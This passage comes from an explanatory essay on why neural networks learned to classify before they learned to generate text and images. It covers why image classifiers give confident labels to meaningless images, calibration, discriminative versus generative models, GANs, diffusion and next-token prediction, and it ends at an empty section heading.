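# Recognition and open-ended generation in neural networks, and why image classifiers make confident errors

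## Recognition, generation and a classifier's confidence

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the 2010s they became good at reading handwritten digits and naming the object in a photograph. They were much worse at producing text and pictures. Their text soon became incoherent, and their pictures were mostly small and blurred. Researchers also noticed that an image recogniser could label a square of television static as a lion and assign that label a probability above 99%.

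The gap between recognising and producing has largely closed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that people mostly distinguish AI-made text and images from human work at about chance level. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), people who watched short clips of someone speaking caught only 52.6% of the AI-generated ones. Classifiers still give confident labels to meaningless pictures. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) got such labels from newer classifiers with images that were almost entirely black.

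A recognition task has an answer from a small fixed set, such as the ten digits. In open-ended generation, a model produces a text, an image or some other long output, and many different outputs would be acceptable. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It only has to learn which label fits an input best, whereas a generative model has to learn what the inputs themselves look like. Much of the explanation for both observations starts from this difference.

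### Digits and photographs

Most of the early evidence comes from two collections of labelled images. One of them, MNIST, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Employees of the US Census Bureau and high-school students supplied the handwriting. LeNet-5, a network from 1998, misclassified 82 of the test images, an error rate of 0.8%. Some of the 82 are ambiguous to anyone, but people can easily read several of the others.

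The version of ImageNet that researchers usually mean has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of dog. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) reports that AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, had an error rate of 40.7%, meaning that its top choice was wrong for that share of test photographs. Random guessing among 1,000 equally common classes would be wrong 99.9% of the time. GoogLeNet, from 2014, reduced the error rate to 31.3%. These older figures are relevant here because the first experiments on confident errors used LeNet and AlexNet.

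### From pixels to probabilities

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For an MNIST digit, the input is the brightness of each of the image's 784 pixels. The output depends on the input and on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that multiply the values passing through the network.

The simplest version gives each of the ten digits a score, which is a weighted sum of the 784 pixel values plus a constant. Its 7,850 adjustable numbers are enough to classify roughly 88% of the MNIST test digits correctly. A deep network has more layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple bent or curved function, so units in later layers can respond to strokes, corners and eventually larger shapes.

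Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network processes some labelled examples, and a formula called the loss measures the mismatch between its outputs and the correct labels as a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the training program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers it. LeNet-5 went through its whole training set twenty times in this way.

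The raw score that a classifier gives a class is the logit of that class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. To get probabilities, modern classifiers usually apply the softmax formula, which for K classes with logits z₁ to z_K gives class k the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where e is about 2.718. The results are all positive and sum to 1. Here is the calculation for an imaginary classifier with three classes:

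| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Softmax probability | Loss if this class is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 84.4% | 0.17 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 11.4% | 2.17 |
| Fox | 0 | 1.00 | 4.2% | 3.17 |

The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence is the highest of the three probabilities, 84.4%.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three leaves the percentages unchanged, so they don't show whether every class scored well or every class scored badly. Softmax is also sensitive to scale, so doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 raises confidence to 98.0% without changing the ranking. Because the percentages must sum to 100% over the listed classes, this classifier scores a photograph of a teapot as some mixture of cat, dog and fox. The designers of LeNet-5 used an output layer that measured how far an input lay from a fixed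 template for each character, partly so that the system could reject shapes that were not characters.

The last column of the table shows cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For a single example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true class. Confident errors therefore produce a large loss, such as 4.61 when the true class received 1% and 6.91 when it received 0.1%.

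With unlimited data, cross-entropy loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). So in principle the loss rewards accurate probabilities as well as accurate labels. In practice the data are finite, and a large network can eventually label nearly all of its training images correctly. It can then reduce the loss further just by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%, whether or not its accuracy on new images justifies that confidence.

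### Confidence and calibration

The softmax formula does not guarantee that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. How closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be measured empirically. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 900 of them should be right. With perfect calibration, a fraction p of all answers with confidence p would be correct, for every value of p.

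Since a classifier rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 540 (90%) are right, and another holds 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, of which 280 (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 points and 0 points. Weighted by the number of answers in each bin, they average 3 points. This average is the expected calibration error, the main measure that Guo and colleagues used.

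Guo and colleagues' best-known comparison tests a 5-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2015, on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet's training suggests why. Late in training, its error rate on test images was still falling, from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on the same images got worse, so its labels were improving while its probabilities were getting worse. Greater depth and width were also associated with worse calibration, as were some changes in training practice, though they did not claim to have shown causation.

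This finding does not hold for all large or accurate networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurements on later image classifiers and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated. This was especially true of designs without convolution, which LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet all use. Convolution slides the same small filter across every part of an image.

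A perfectly calibrated classifier can also be useless, as it would be if it gave each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% for every image. More important for confident errors, calibration is an average over some population of inputs, normally test images of the same kind as the training images. A classifier that is well calibrated on photographs of animals and furniture may therefore be poorly calibrated on static.

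### Models of labels and models of inputs

Write x for an input, such as an image, and y for a label. A discriminative model is a model of p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input. An ordinary image classifier belongs here: as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put it, a network that trains with softmax and cross-entropy represents the distribution of the label given the input. A generative model is a model of the inputs themselves, p(x), or of inputs and labels together, p(x,y). The quantities are linked by

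$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$$

so a model of the joint probability contains everything that a classifier has and something more.

An example with invented numbers shows why p(x), the probability of the image itself, is useful. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only labels, and a generative model gives a certain square of static a joint probability of 9 × 10⁻³¹ with "cat" and 1 × 10⁻³¹ with "dog". Then p(x) is 10⁻³⁰, and p(cat|x) is 90%. If a normal photograph of a cat has a p(x) of about 10⁻²⁰, the static is about ten billion times less probable than the photograph. But a discriminative model that got p(y|x) exactly right would output only its 90% confidence in "cat". That figure correctly compares the two labels but doesn't indicate whether the picture shows an animal.

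Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that this difference explains why meaningless images get confident labels. A discriminative model divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it labels "lion" can be far larger than the region that contains photographs of lions. They suggested that a model with access to p(x) could lower its confidence when p(x) was low. They could not test the idea because the generative models of 2015 could not handle images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

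### How researchers put it at the time

The split was common knowledge in the field by the middle of the decade. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) opened *Generative Adversarial Nets* by observing that deep learning's most striking successes had involved discriminative models, usually ones that map a rich sensory input to a class label, and that deep generative models had had "less of an impact". They attributed this to probability calculations that were too large to carry out, and avoided them by training one network to produce samples and another to tell those samples from real data. Their samples were digits, faces and tiny colour photographs, and they claimed only that these were competitive with the better earlier work. Their method also leaves p(x) implicit, so a network can generate images without supplying the number that Nguyen and colleagues wanted for spotting strange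 ones.

François Chollet, who created a widely used neural network library, went further in *The limitations of deep learning*, published on The Keras Blog in May 2017. He wrote that the field's only real success so far was mapping one space to another with a continuous transformation, given large amounts of human-annotated data. He argued that a network could not be trained to generate source code from a product description, even with millions of examples pairing the two. He expected larger networks and more data to relieve such limits only superficially. This was a fair description of what networks could do in 2017, but the forecast was wrong, since language models now write working software from descriptions.

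People also often cite the psychologist Gary Marcus for the split, but his claim is conditional. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) held that the technique "excels at solving closed-end classification problems", where many possible signals map onto a limited number of categories, provided there is enough data and the test cases closely resemble the training cases. AlexNet, with 60 million weights and about a million distinct examples, met both conditions in what he called the "very finite world of ImageNet".

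When Marcus wrote that deep learning struggled with open-ended problems, though, he mostly meant inference and language understanding, such as working out how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes or whether Prince William is taller than his baby son. He mentions models that create synthetic images only in a footnote, as a less popular application outside the article's scope. His article is therefore good evidence of how people saw recognition in 2018, but only indirect evidence about generation. His second condition has held up better than the broader pessimism, since a square of static is about as different from the training cases as an image can be.

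### Four things that go by the name of error

Discussions of unreliable classifiers often run together four different things:

- An ordinary mistake is a wrong label for a normal input, such as a hasty 4 that the network reads as a 9.
- Poor calibration is a mismatch, over many answers, between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.
- A fooling image is an image that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labels with high confidence.
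- An adversarial example is a real input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong.

These problems can occur separately. A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes ordinary mistakes, and about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be wrong. An adversarial example has a correct label that any person can see. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs until AlexNet labelled them "ostrich", but the photographs still looked like the original objects. For a fooling image, none of the labels on the classifier's list is correct.

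Good calibration does not protect a classifier against fooling images. Vision transformers were among the classifiers without convolution that did well in the calibration tests by Minderer and colleagues. But when Gupta and colleagues compared AlexNet, a ResNet and a vision transformer, the transformer was the easiest to fool.

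## Why a label is easier to learn than an image or a text

A label is far smaller than an image or a text, and it depends on only part of the input. Usually only one label is right, and a computer can check it. Each difference helps explain why networks learned to label well before they learned to generate images or text well, but each explanation is incomplete. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

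### The size of the output

A choice among K equally likely options carries log₂ K bits of information. Naming a digit therefore takes about 3.3 bits, and picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three brightness values per pixel and eight bits per value, so its raw size is 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits. All 1.3 million ImageNet training labels together come to about 13 million bits, roughly as many as eight such images.

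Raw size is only an upper limit on the information in a real photograph, because its pixels are far from independent. A good model of images can use this dependence to compress them. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the average of −log₂ p(x) over a set of images is the number of bits per image that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would need. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) starts from the premise that real data have low-dimensional structure inside a high-dimensional space, and that learning means finding this structure.

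Some tasks with large outputs also worked early. Google's translation service switched to neural networks in 2016, and by then other networks could label every pixel of a photograph as road, car or sky, a task called image segmentation. With 20 possible labels per pixel, the label map for a 256 by 256 photograph has room for about 283,000 bits. But the photograph settles nearly all of them, apart from some doubt along the edges of objects. What counts is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known, which information theory calls conditional entropy:

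$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(y|x)$$

On this measure, drawing a picture from a label is still a far bigger job than naming the picture. The two directions are linked by

$$H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) \le \log_2 K$$

The left side is how much the label reduces uncertainty about the image, and the middle is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the label. They are always equal, and neither can exceed the information in the label. Learning that a photograph shows a lion therefore removes at most 10 bits of uncertainty about the photograph, which leaves details such as the pose, the light and the grass undetermined.

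Images and texts are hard to generate because their parts have to fit together. If the lion's head is on the left and the sun is behind it, those positions constrain thousands of other pixels, and a generator has to learn the constraints. Conditional entropy doesn't measure this difficulty directly. A square of 784 random black or white pixels has the maximum entropy for its size, 784 bits, yet a one-line program can generate it. Peyrichou (2026) notes in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* that in formal grammars, too, unconstrained generation is trivial, while recognition is harder.

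### What a classifier can leave out

Suppose an image consists of a part s that bears on the label y and a remainder r that adds nothing about the label once s is known. Then p(y|s,r) = p(y|s), and a classifier can ignore r. A model of the whole image has to represent p(s,r) = p(s) p(r|s), so it must also learn how r varies with s. For telling cats from dogs, r might include the pattern of the carpet and the direction of the shadows. A generated picture with shadows in inconsistent directions looks wrong even if the cat is drawn correctly.

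The statistician Vladimir Vapnik drew a practical rule from this: solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quoted the rule and then tested how far it holds. They compared two simple methods that end up with the same kind of decision rule, a weighted sum of the input's n features checked against a threshold:

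- Naive Bayes is generative. It counts how often each feature occurs in each class, treats the features as independent within a class, and multiplies the resulting probabilities to see which class fits best.
- Logistic regression is discriminative. It adjusts the weights so that the labels come out right, without modelling the features.

With unlimited data, the discriminative method has lower or equal error. Logistic regression, in the form the proof covers, converges to the best weighted-sum rule. Naive Bayes also produces a weighted-sum rule, so it can't do better, and it usually does worse because its independence assumption is false.

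However, the generative method can need far fewer examples. Ng and Jordan showed that the number of examples logistic regression needs to get close to its final error grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of features, whereas for naive Bayes it may grow only in proportion to log n. This is because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately. With m examples of a class, the chance that one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). Two classes require 2n estimates, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2n times that bound. To be 95% sure that every estimate is within 5 percentage points, about 1,800 examples per class are enough for 100 features, and about 2,700, only 50% more, are enough for 10,000 features.

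Good estimates lead to good predictions only under further conditions, mainly that a fair share of the features carry information about the class. Still, on most of 15 real datasets, naive Bayes did better at first, and logistic regression caught up and often overtook it as the training set grew. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) later extended the log n result to more than two classes. It also found that naive Bayes approached its final error faster than logistic regression when both used features from modern vision networks.

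This supports Vapnik's rule for anyone with a very large labelled dataset, such as ImageNet. Naive Bayes learns quickly because it ignores nearly all the ways pixels depend on each other. If it drew a 7, it would choose each pixel independently and produce a speckled smudge. Its speed therefore doesn't mean that a good model of images is quick to learn.

With large networks the discriminative advantage is less secure. *Classification-Denoising Networks* offers a reason: the 2024 paper argues that simple models suffer mainly from bias, meaning error from wrong assumptions that more data cannot remove, and that this is why the field first favoured discriminative training. More flexible models have less bias, so the generative approach can regain the advantage. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, tested the question in 2,835 training runs on nine text datasets,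 using transformers, the design behind most current language models. The results depended on size:

- With one layer, only the discriminative network improved much as the data grew, so there was no early generative lead.
- With six layers, the old pattern held between a generative diffusion model, which led on small samples, and the discriminative network, which overtook it.
- With twelve layers, generative models led on small samples, and on the full data the best performer was a network that had learned to fill in hidden words.

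Because a classifier can ignore much of its input, it can also fail to learn the features that matter. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used a collection of images of land birds and water birds in which most birds appear against the matching background. A classifier can get most of the training images right from the background alone. Once it does so confidently, the loss on those images is close to zero, so further training on them teaches it little about the birds. On the group of test images where it did worst, an ordinary classifier was right 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

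Li and colleagues compared this with a generative classifier, which tries each label and picks the one under which its model best accounts for the image. It was right 79.4% of the time on the same group. It has to model both the bird and the background, so it can weigh each by how reliably that feature goes with the label. On a collection of online comments, its overall accuracy was lower than the standard classifier's (79.8% against 90.6%), though it still did better on the worst-served group.

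A classifier can work well without discarding information. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes a network whose input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer, and it performed as well on ImageNet as ordinary networks with a similar number of layers. So the classifier's advantage is that its loss doesn't penalise it for getting irrelevant detail wrong, whether or not it keeps that detail.

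### Many right answers

Suppose a pixel in the next frame of a video is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and a network must predict it with a single number a. Squared error was an obvious choice of loss for such tasks. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The expected squared error is lowest, at 0.25, when the prediction a is 0.5. Guessing 0 or 1 gives an expected error of 0.5. The best prediction is therefore grey, even though the pixel is always black or white. Similarly, if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the frame that minimizes expected squared error shows a half-transparent ball on each side.

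A classifier can face the same uncertainty without harm. If an ambiguous scrawl is a 4 half the time and a 9 half the time, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each label 50%. Giving one label 99% raises the expected loss to 2.31. The classifier's 0.5 is the correct probability of each label, whereas 0.5 in the video is a colour.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, gave this explanation for the blurred frames that video-prediction networks produced. Their networks received four frames and predicted the fifth. They tested the networks on 378 clips and scored the moving parts of the picture by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which rises as squared error falls. The network trained to minimize squared error scored 27.6, lower than the 28.6 from copying the last input frame.

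Averaging can't fully explain that score, because an average should do well on a measure based on squared error. The network must have had other weaknesses. For example, it had learned from small patches of sports footage, while the test clips came from a different collection.

Changing the loss to absolute error, which favours the median over the mean, raised the score considerably, to 28.7. Mathieu and colleagues then added a term that penalised misplaced or missing edges, and a second network that learned to tell predicted frames from real ones, as in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The second network can easily detect an averaged frame, because real clips never continue that way. With both additions and some further training on larger patches, the score reached 31.5, just below the 31.6 of a method that estimated each pixel's motion and continued it along the same path.

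The blur comes from training a network to give one best answer under a loss that rewards averages. An image network could instead output a probability for each pixel, but separate probabilities aren't enough. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always match, both black or both white. A network that correctly gives each a 50% chance of being white, then draws them independently, will produce a mismatched pair half the time. Listing a probability for every possible picture would avoid this, but even 28 by 28 black-and-white pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures. Next-token prediction avoids listing every possible output by choosing a text piece by piece, each based on the pieces before it. Diffusion avoids it by turning noise into an image in many small steps.

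### Marking the result

Comparing a digit classifier's answers with the correct labels gives an error rate that is easy to understand. A generated picture or essay has no single correct answer to compare it with. Comparing a generated picture with a real one pixel by pixel works badly, because a tiny shift can change thousands of pixel values. In an example from Theis and colleagues, moving a small photograph by two pixels made a different training image its nearest match.

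The usual automatic alternative was likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real images it has not seen. Theis and colleagues showed that, for images with many pixels, likelihood and the look of a model's samples are largely independent. A table that stores the training images and hands them out at random produces perfect pictures, but assigns almost no probability to new ones. The reverse case is stranger. Take a good model p and a model q of pure static, and build a mixture that uses q 99% of the time:

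$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100$$

A mixture that produces static for 99 of every 100 images and samples from a good model for the other loses at most ln 100, or about 4.61, units of log-likelihood per image compared with the good model alone. Log-likelihoods of different models of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide can differ by thousands of units, so the mixture can score almost as well as the good model even though nearly all its images are static.

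The same mixture would still be a good classifier. The static model assigns so little probability to a real photograph that the label depends almost entirely on the good model. Training a model to classify well therefore does very little to make it produce good samples, even when the model is generative.

Another common score, the Parzen window estimate, did even worse. It takes a large set of a model's samples, spreads a little probability around each, and measures how probable the test images are under the result. Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to evaluate their adversarial networks. On MNIST, real training digits scored 243. Theis and colleagues grouped the training digits into 10,000 clusters and used the average of each cluster as a sample. These averages scored 313, which is better than the real digits.

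A generator still has something to learn from. Likelihood can be computed for many models, and it gives training a clear direction, as cross-entropy does for a classifier. Some long outputs can also be scored automatically, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. But a better score may not mean better pictures or essays. Theis and colleagues concluded that evaluation has to match the intended use, and that looking at the samples is appropriate when the aim is to make images. Human judges, however, are slower and more expensive than an answer key, and they disagree with one another.

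### Hinton's opposite advice

Because labels are so small, they also give a network little information to learn from. Hinton used this to argue, in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (2006, published as a book chapter in 2007), that a network should learn to generate images before it learns to classify them. With K classes, a labelled example provides at most log₂ K bits about how images map to classes. For MNIST, that is about 200,000 bits for the whole training set, while Hinton's digit network had some 1.7 million weights. The images contain much more information. In his example of pictures of a dog, the dog's position, size, shape and colour explain most of the pattern in the pixels. Some of these hidden causes also predict the label very well, so a network that finds them first can learn the labels more easily.

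Hinton's method first trained the network one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer of feature detectors learned to reconstruct the digit images, and each later layer learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer before it. Backpropagation with labels then made small adjustments. Hinton tested the method on a hard version of MNIST in which the program has no information about which pixels are neighbours. The pretrained networks had an average error rate of about 1.12%, against 1.6% for the best published result from backpropagation alone. A network of the same design without the generative pretraining had an error rate of 2.27%, about twice as high.

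Another of his networks modelled images and labels together and could draw digits on request. Its error rate was 1.25%. Further training that combined the generative and discriminative objectives lowered this to 0.97%, a record for that version of the task.

Hinton wrote that fitting a generative model "wastes a lot of the discriminative capacity" if the goal is only to classify, and that generative models rarely classify better than good discriminative ones. The network that drew digits took a week to train. The best MNIST result of the time, an error rate of 0.4%, came from using backpropagation to train a network whose design did take into account which pixels were neighbours, with artificially distorted copies of the digits as training data.

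In 2012, AlexNet learned to classify images from labels alone, without first learning the structure of the images as Hinton had recommended. Li and colleagues note that discriminative training has dominated classification since. A million labelled photographs supplied enough information for accurate classification, at least on similar photographs. Hinton's approach has held up better for text. The hidden-word network that performed best in the twelve-layer comparison by Kasa and colleagues had to model the sentences as well as the labels. They attribute its success to the effect Hinton wanted, in which learning the structure of the input steers the network towards solutions that also work on new examples.

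## How generation was built from many small predictions

Most of the progress in generation since 2014 came from three methods: next-token prediction, adversarial networks and diffusion. Each replaces the job of producing a whole text or image with a smaller task that has a known answer. A language model picks the next piece of text from a list. One network in an adversarial pair sorts images into real and generated. A diffusion network estimates how much noise a program has added to a picture.

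These tasks need no human labels. The next piece of text is already in the document, and the program records which images it generated and what noise it added. Backpropagation can then train the network, as it does for a classifier.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of a text x with n tokens is the product of the probability of each token given the ones before it:

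$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. This is a rule of probability and involves no approximation. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and "cats", "chase" and "mice" are one token each. With invented probabilities, it scores the sentence "cats chase mice" as follows:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Cross-entropy loss |
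|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | cats | 2% | 3.91 |
| cats | chase | 5% | 3.00 |
| cats chase | mice | 40% | 0.92 |

The probability of the whole sentence is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. The three losses add up to 7.82, which is −ln 0.0004. Lowering the classification loss at each position therefore raises the probability of the whole text.

Each row is an ordinary classification problem with 50,000 classes, and the network uses softmax and cross-entropy as an image classifier does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training as supervised multi-class classification. There are 125 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, but the network never has to list them because it outputs only 50,000 numbers at a time.

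To generate text, a program draws a token from the first set of probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 classifications. If a sentence could continue in several good ways, the network gives each a share of the probability, the program picks one, and later predictions take that choice into account. This also solves the problem of two neighbouring pixels that always match. The network gives the first pixel a 50% chance of being white, and once the program chooses a colour, the network gives the second pixel a 100% chance of matching it.

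Text also provides more training signal than labelled photographs. An ImageNet label carries at most 10 bits of information, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, and every token in a document is a training example. Tokens carry less information than this on average because much of a text is predictable, but text is far more abundant than labelled photographs.

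### Learning from a network that spots fakes

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is really two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the pair on a single objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

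The first average runs over real images and the second over generated ones. Training D to maximise the sum is the same as training a two-class classifier with cross-entropy. Training G to minimise the sum pushes it towards generating images that D classifies as real. Because D is a neural network, backpropagation can compute how changing each pixel would affect D's output, and then how G's weights should change to alter those pixels.

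For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

If an image is three times as probable among real images as among generated ones, the ideal D outputs 75%. If the two distributions are identical, it outputs 50% for every image, and the objective reaches its minimum of −ln 4, about −1.39.

Early in training, this objective gives the generator a very weak signal. Generated images are so obviously fake that D may give them only a 1% probability of being real. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to D's logit then has a magnitude of only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to maximise log D instead. The game keeps the same balance point, but the slope is now 0.99, which makes the signal 99 times as strong.

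They also proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one under ideal conditions, in which the discriminator always reaches its optimum and training adjusts the generated distribution directly. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that this loses convexity, a mathematical property the proof depends on.

The best-known failure in practice is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. If D stays fixed while G trains, G does best on the objective by turning every z into the single image D rates highest. Goodfellow and colleagues called this collapse "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training G too much without updating D.

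An ideal discriminator would penalize collapse. Suppose the real images are the ten digits in equal numbers and the generator draws only 7s, but draws them perfectly. Among 7s, generated images are ten times as common as real ones, so the ideal D rates a 7 at 1/11, or 9%, and every other digit at 100%. The objective is then about −0.34, well above −1.39. In practice, though, the discriminator learns gradually and often lags behind the generator. By the time it has learned to rate 7s low, the generator can switch to 4s.

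### Removing noise a little at a time

Diffusion starts from the fact that ruining a picture is easy. A program adds a little random noise, then a little more, until only static is left. A network learns to reverse the process. The version that made the method popular comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who used 1,000 steps. The program doesn't have to go through them one by one during training, because there is a direct formula for the noisy image at step t:

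$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve separately for every pixel value, and ᾱ_t is the fraction of the original image's variance that remains at step t. With Ho and colleagues' settings, ᾱ_t falls from 0.9999 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last.

One round of training works like this:

1. Take a training image, a random step number t and a fresh sample of noise ε.
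2. Mix the image and the noise with the formula above.
3. Give the network the mixture and the step number, and have it estimate ε.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. This isn't classification, since the answer is a long list of numbers, but it resembles a recognition task in having one known answer that a computer can check. To make a new image, the program starts with pure static and goes through the steps in reverse. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, except at the very end.

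Squared error blurred the predicted video frames, but it works here because the program doesn't jump straight to the network's first guess. The network still averages over the possible images. Given pure static, almost any picture is possible, so its implied guess at the clean image is a featureless blur. The program moves only a tiny distance towards that guess. The random noise tips the picture slightly towards some possibilities and away from others, so the next guess is an average over a narrower range.

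A single pixel can show this. It is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability. Suppose its noisy value is 0.3 when half the variance is noise. White is then 70% likely, so the ideal guess is 0.40, a light grey. Some steps later, noise makes up only a tenth of the variance and the pixel has drifted to 0.8. The ideal guess is now above 0.999, which is effectively white. Another run, starting from different static, could have ended at black.

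There is also a more formal reason to use small steps. An average is misleading when the possible outcomes form separate clusters, such as a ball on the left or a ball on the right. Ho and colleagues relied on an earlier result that, when each noising step is small, the reverse step also follows a bell curve, which has one peak and is fully described by its average and spread. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper that also explains diffusion, similarly attributes the good samples to the network only having to predict the average of a distribution with a single peak. Strictly, that distribution has a single peak at any step size if the clean image is known. Small steps make this nearly true when the clean image is unknown.

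The network could predict the clean image directly, but Ho and colleagues found early on that this gave worse samples. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the noise has the same simple statistics at every step, while the image is almost invisible at the noisiest steps.

Ho and colleagues' choice of loss mattered more. The theory behind diffusion assigns a weight to the loss at each step, and they got much better pictures by dropping the weights. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through an image classifier and compares the statistics of its internal features. On small colour photographs, dropping the weights improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17, where lower is better. The weights had emphasised images with hardly any noise, where the remaining errors are too small to see. Likelihood got slightly worse, with the bits needed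 per colour value rising from 3.70 to 3.75, and a next-pixel model had already reached 2.80. The pictures looked better even though likelihood fell, much as Theis and colleagues had warned could happen.

### How quality changed

GANs improved quickly. On one standard set of photographs 32 pixels wide, a GAN from 2018 had an FID of 21.7, and by 2020 the best GAN that worked without class labels had reached 3.26. Ho and colleagues' 3.17 was only slightly better, and they described the quality of their 256-pixel-wide pictures of bedrooms and churches as similar to that of an established GAN. Their work changed minds because a network with a plain squared-error loss, and no opposing network to keep in balance, had matched the best adversarial training. In 2022, diffusion-based text-to-image systems such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought the method to the public.

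Generated text improved over the same years, mostly through larger networks and more data. Arora and colleagues gave the opening of a Wikipedia article about a Civil War blockade to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it repeated the same sentence about the blockade being broken on 23 December again and again. Across their test prompts, about 90% of the four-token sequences in text generated this way were repeats, compared with 3% in human writing. Random sampling reduced the repetition, but the text then included invented battles and generals. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022, by which time coherent paragraphs were routine.

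In the blind tests that Ramos reviewed, people could hardly tell recent AI-made text and images from human work. Such tests are better evidence than FID, which depends on the features that one classifier detects.

These tests set a limited standard, though. Participants who can't tell who made a picture may still think it is bad or doesn't match the request. They also usually judge one item at a time, so a generator with severe mode collapse, which produces the same excellent portrait every time, could pass.

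### The argument that errors must pile up

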